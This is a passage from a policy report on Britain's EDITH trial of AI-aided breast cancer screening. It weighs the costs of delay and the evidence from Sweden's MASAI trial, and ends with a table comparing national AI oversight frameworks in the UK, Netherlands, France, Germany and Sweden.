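At least one human reader will look at every image, and human readers will settle disagreements. To count as a success, a method must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading and call back no more than two extra women per 1,000. The organisers chose the detection target to match the improvement in MASAI.

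Each centre in the British trial will use one AI product, assigned at random, and towards the end the researchers will compare several products on the same images. MASAI tested only one product, and it took place in Sweden, which invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. British women wait three years, so a cancer that AI misses has longer to grow before the next mammogram. These are good reasons for a British trial, but they don't necessarily justify keeping AI out of every screening unit until the trial finishes.

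One risk of waiting is that the evidence will be about software that companies no longer sell. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, compared two versions of the program that MASAI used. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. An update can improve one result and leave another unchanged, and a programme can't predict which will happen from a trial of an old version. EDITH's researchers also plan to develop a method for monitoring the software during a national rollout, which would help with this problem.

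According to a Cambridge University statement reported by 张 (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, the NHS will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present method. The government's original announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, was less careful. It says that the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the work of two "safely and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test whether it does.

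England's trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over the next three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The researchers will first analyse detection and callbacks, and will need about three more years of follow-up to count interval cancers. If recruitment ends in late 2029, they can't have complete figures before late 2032.

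The delay could postpone many cancer diagnoses. About 2.1 million women a year have breast screening in the UK, so finding one extra cancer per 1,000 would mean about 2,100 more found at screening each year. Many of the women with these cancers would otherwise be diagnosed later, when treatment may be harder, but some would have had a cancer that never caused trouble. But two extra callbacks per 1,000 would also mean about 4,200 more women a year having tests and an anxious wait.

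The committee's caution was well founded in 2021, when most systems performed worse than one radiologist. Since MASAI's full results came out in January 2026, a complete bar has been harder to defend, at least for a method that keeps two readers and adds AI as an extra check. That method wouldn't save readers' time, though, and saving time is much of what the NHS wants. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that AI won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

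The government caused some of the delay. The committee asked for better evidence in 2021, and the government took more than three years to announce a trial, which then started late. A national body that restricts use until trial results are available can do much less damage if somebody funds the trial promptly.

### Whether fuller frameworks go with more use

| Country | Safety duty on the hospital | National verdicts on named tools | Money tied to a verdict | Guidance for clinicians | Evidence of routine use |
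|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Safety case under DCB0160, in England, often missing | NICE, including contouring, stroke and chest X-ray tools | For heart CT, but not for most tools | Royal colleges and NICE | 75% of radiology departments and 81% of cancer centres in 2025; breast screening still at the trial stage |
| Netherlands | Risk analysis under a hospital covenant | No equivalent of NICE's contouring verdict | None for hospital AI | Guideline on prediction algorithms, 2021 | At least 23 of 69 radiology departments in 2022 |
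| France | General device rules; doctors must also inform patients | HAS, when makers seek reimbursement | Remote monitoring and digital treatments | HAS guide to generative AI, 2025 | No comparable count of departments |
| Germany | Trained users and a device safety officer | Federal institute, for patients' apps | Patients' apps | Guideline on breast screening covers AI | Contouring common among surveyed specialists; half of the breast screening programme, by Vara's figure |
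| Sweden | Safety checks and risk management by the care provider | Regional council, for selected technologies | Regions decide | General device rules, not specific to AI | Breast screening with AI at some sites |

The UK has the most complete set of national instruments in this table, especially for hospital imaging. It also has the best data on use, because of the radiologists' census, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its specialists use AI more. The Dutch result is the most useful check on the British one. At least a third of Dutch departments were using certified AI in 2022 without a NICE verdict or national funding. The Netherlands did have a hospital covenant and a guideline, so its result doesn't show what happens in a country without any framework.

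The comparison also gives little support to the idea that specialists would have adopted more AI if funding had been tied to the outcome of an assessment. France and Germany have the clearest routes from evidence to payment, but these are for products that patients use. If either country extended its scheme to hospital software, that could provide the missing test of this idea.

National decisions have had their clearest effect where a national body controls how doctors work. NICE advised against routine use of chest X-ray AI, but dozens of English trusts installed it with money from NHS England. Breast screening units could not do the same, although many of their radiologists work in departments that use AI for other scans. Germany's two-reader rule has had a similar effect, because it let AI spread as an assistant but not replace a reader. In Denmark and Sweden, where regions run the screening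 programmes, AI took over some of the radiologists' reading years ago, on weaker evidence than Britain now has.
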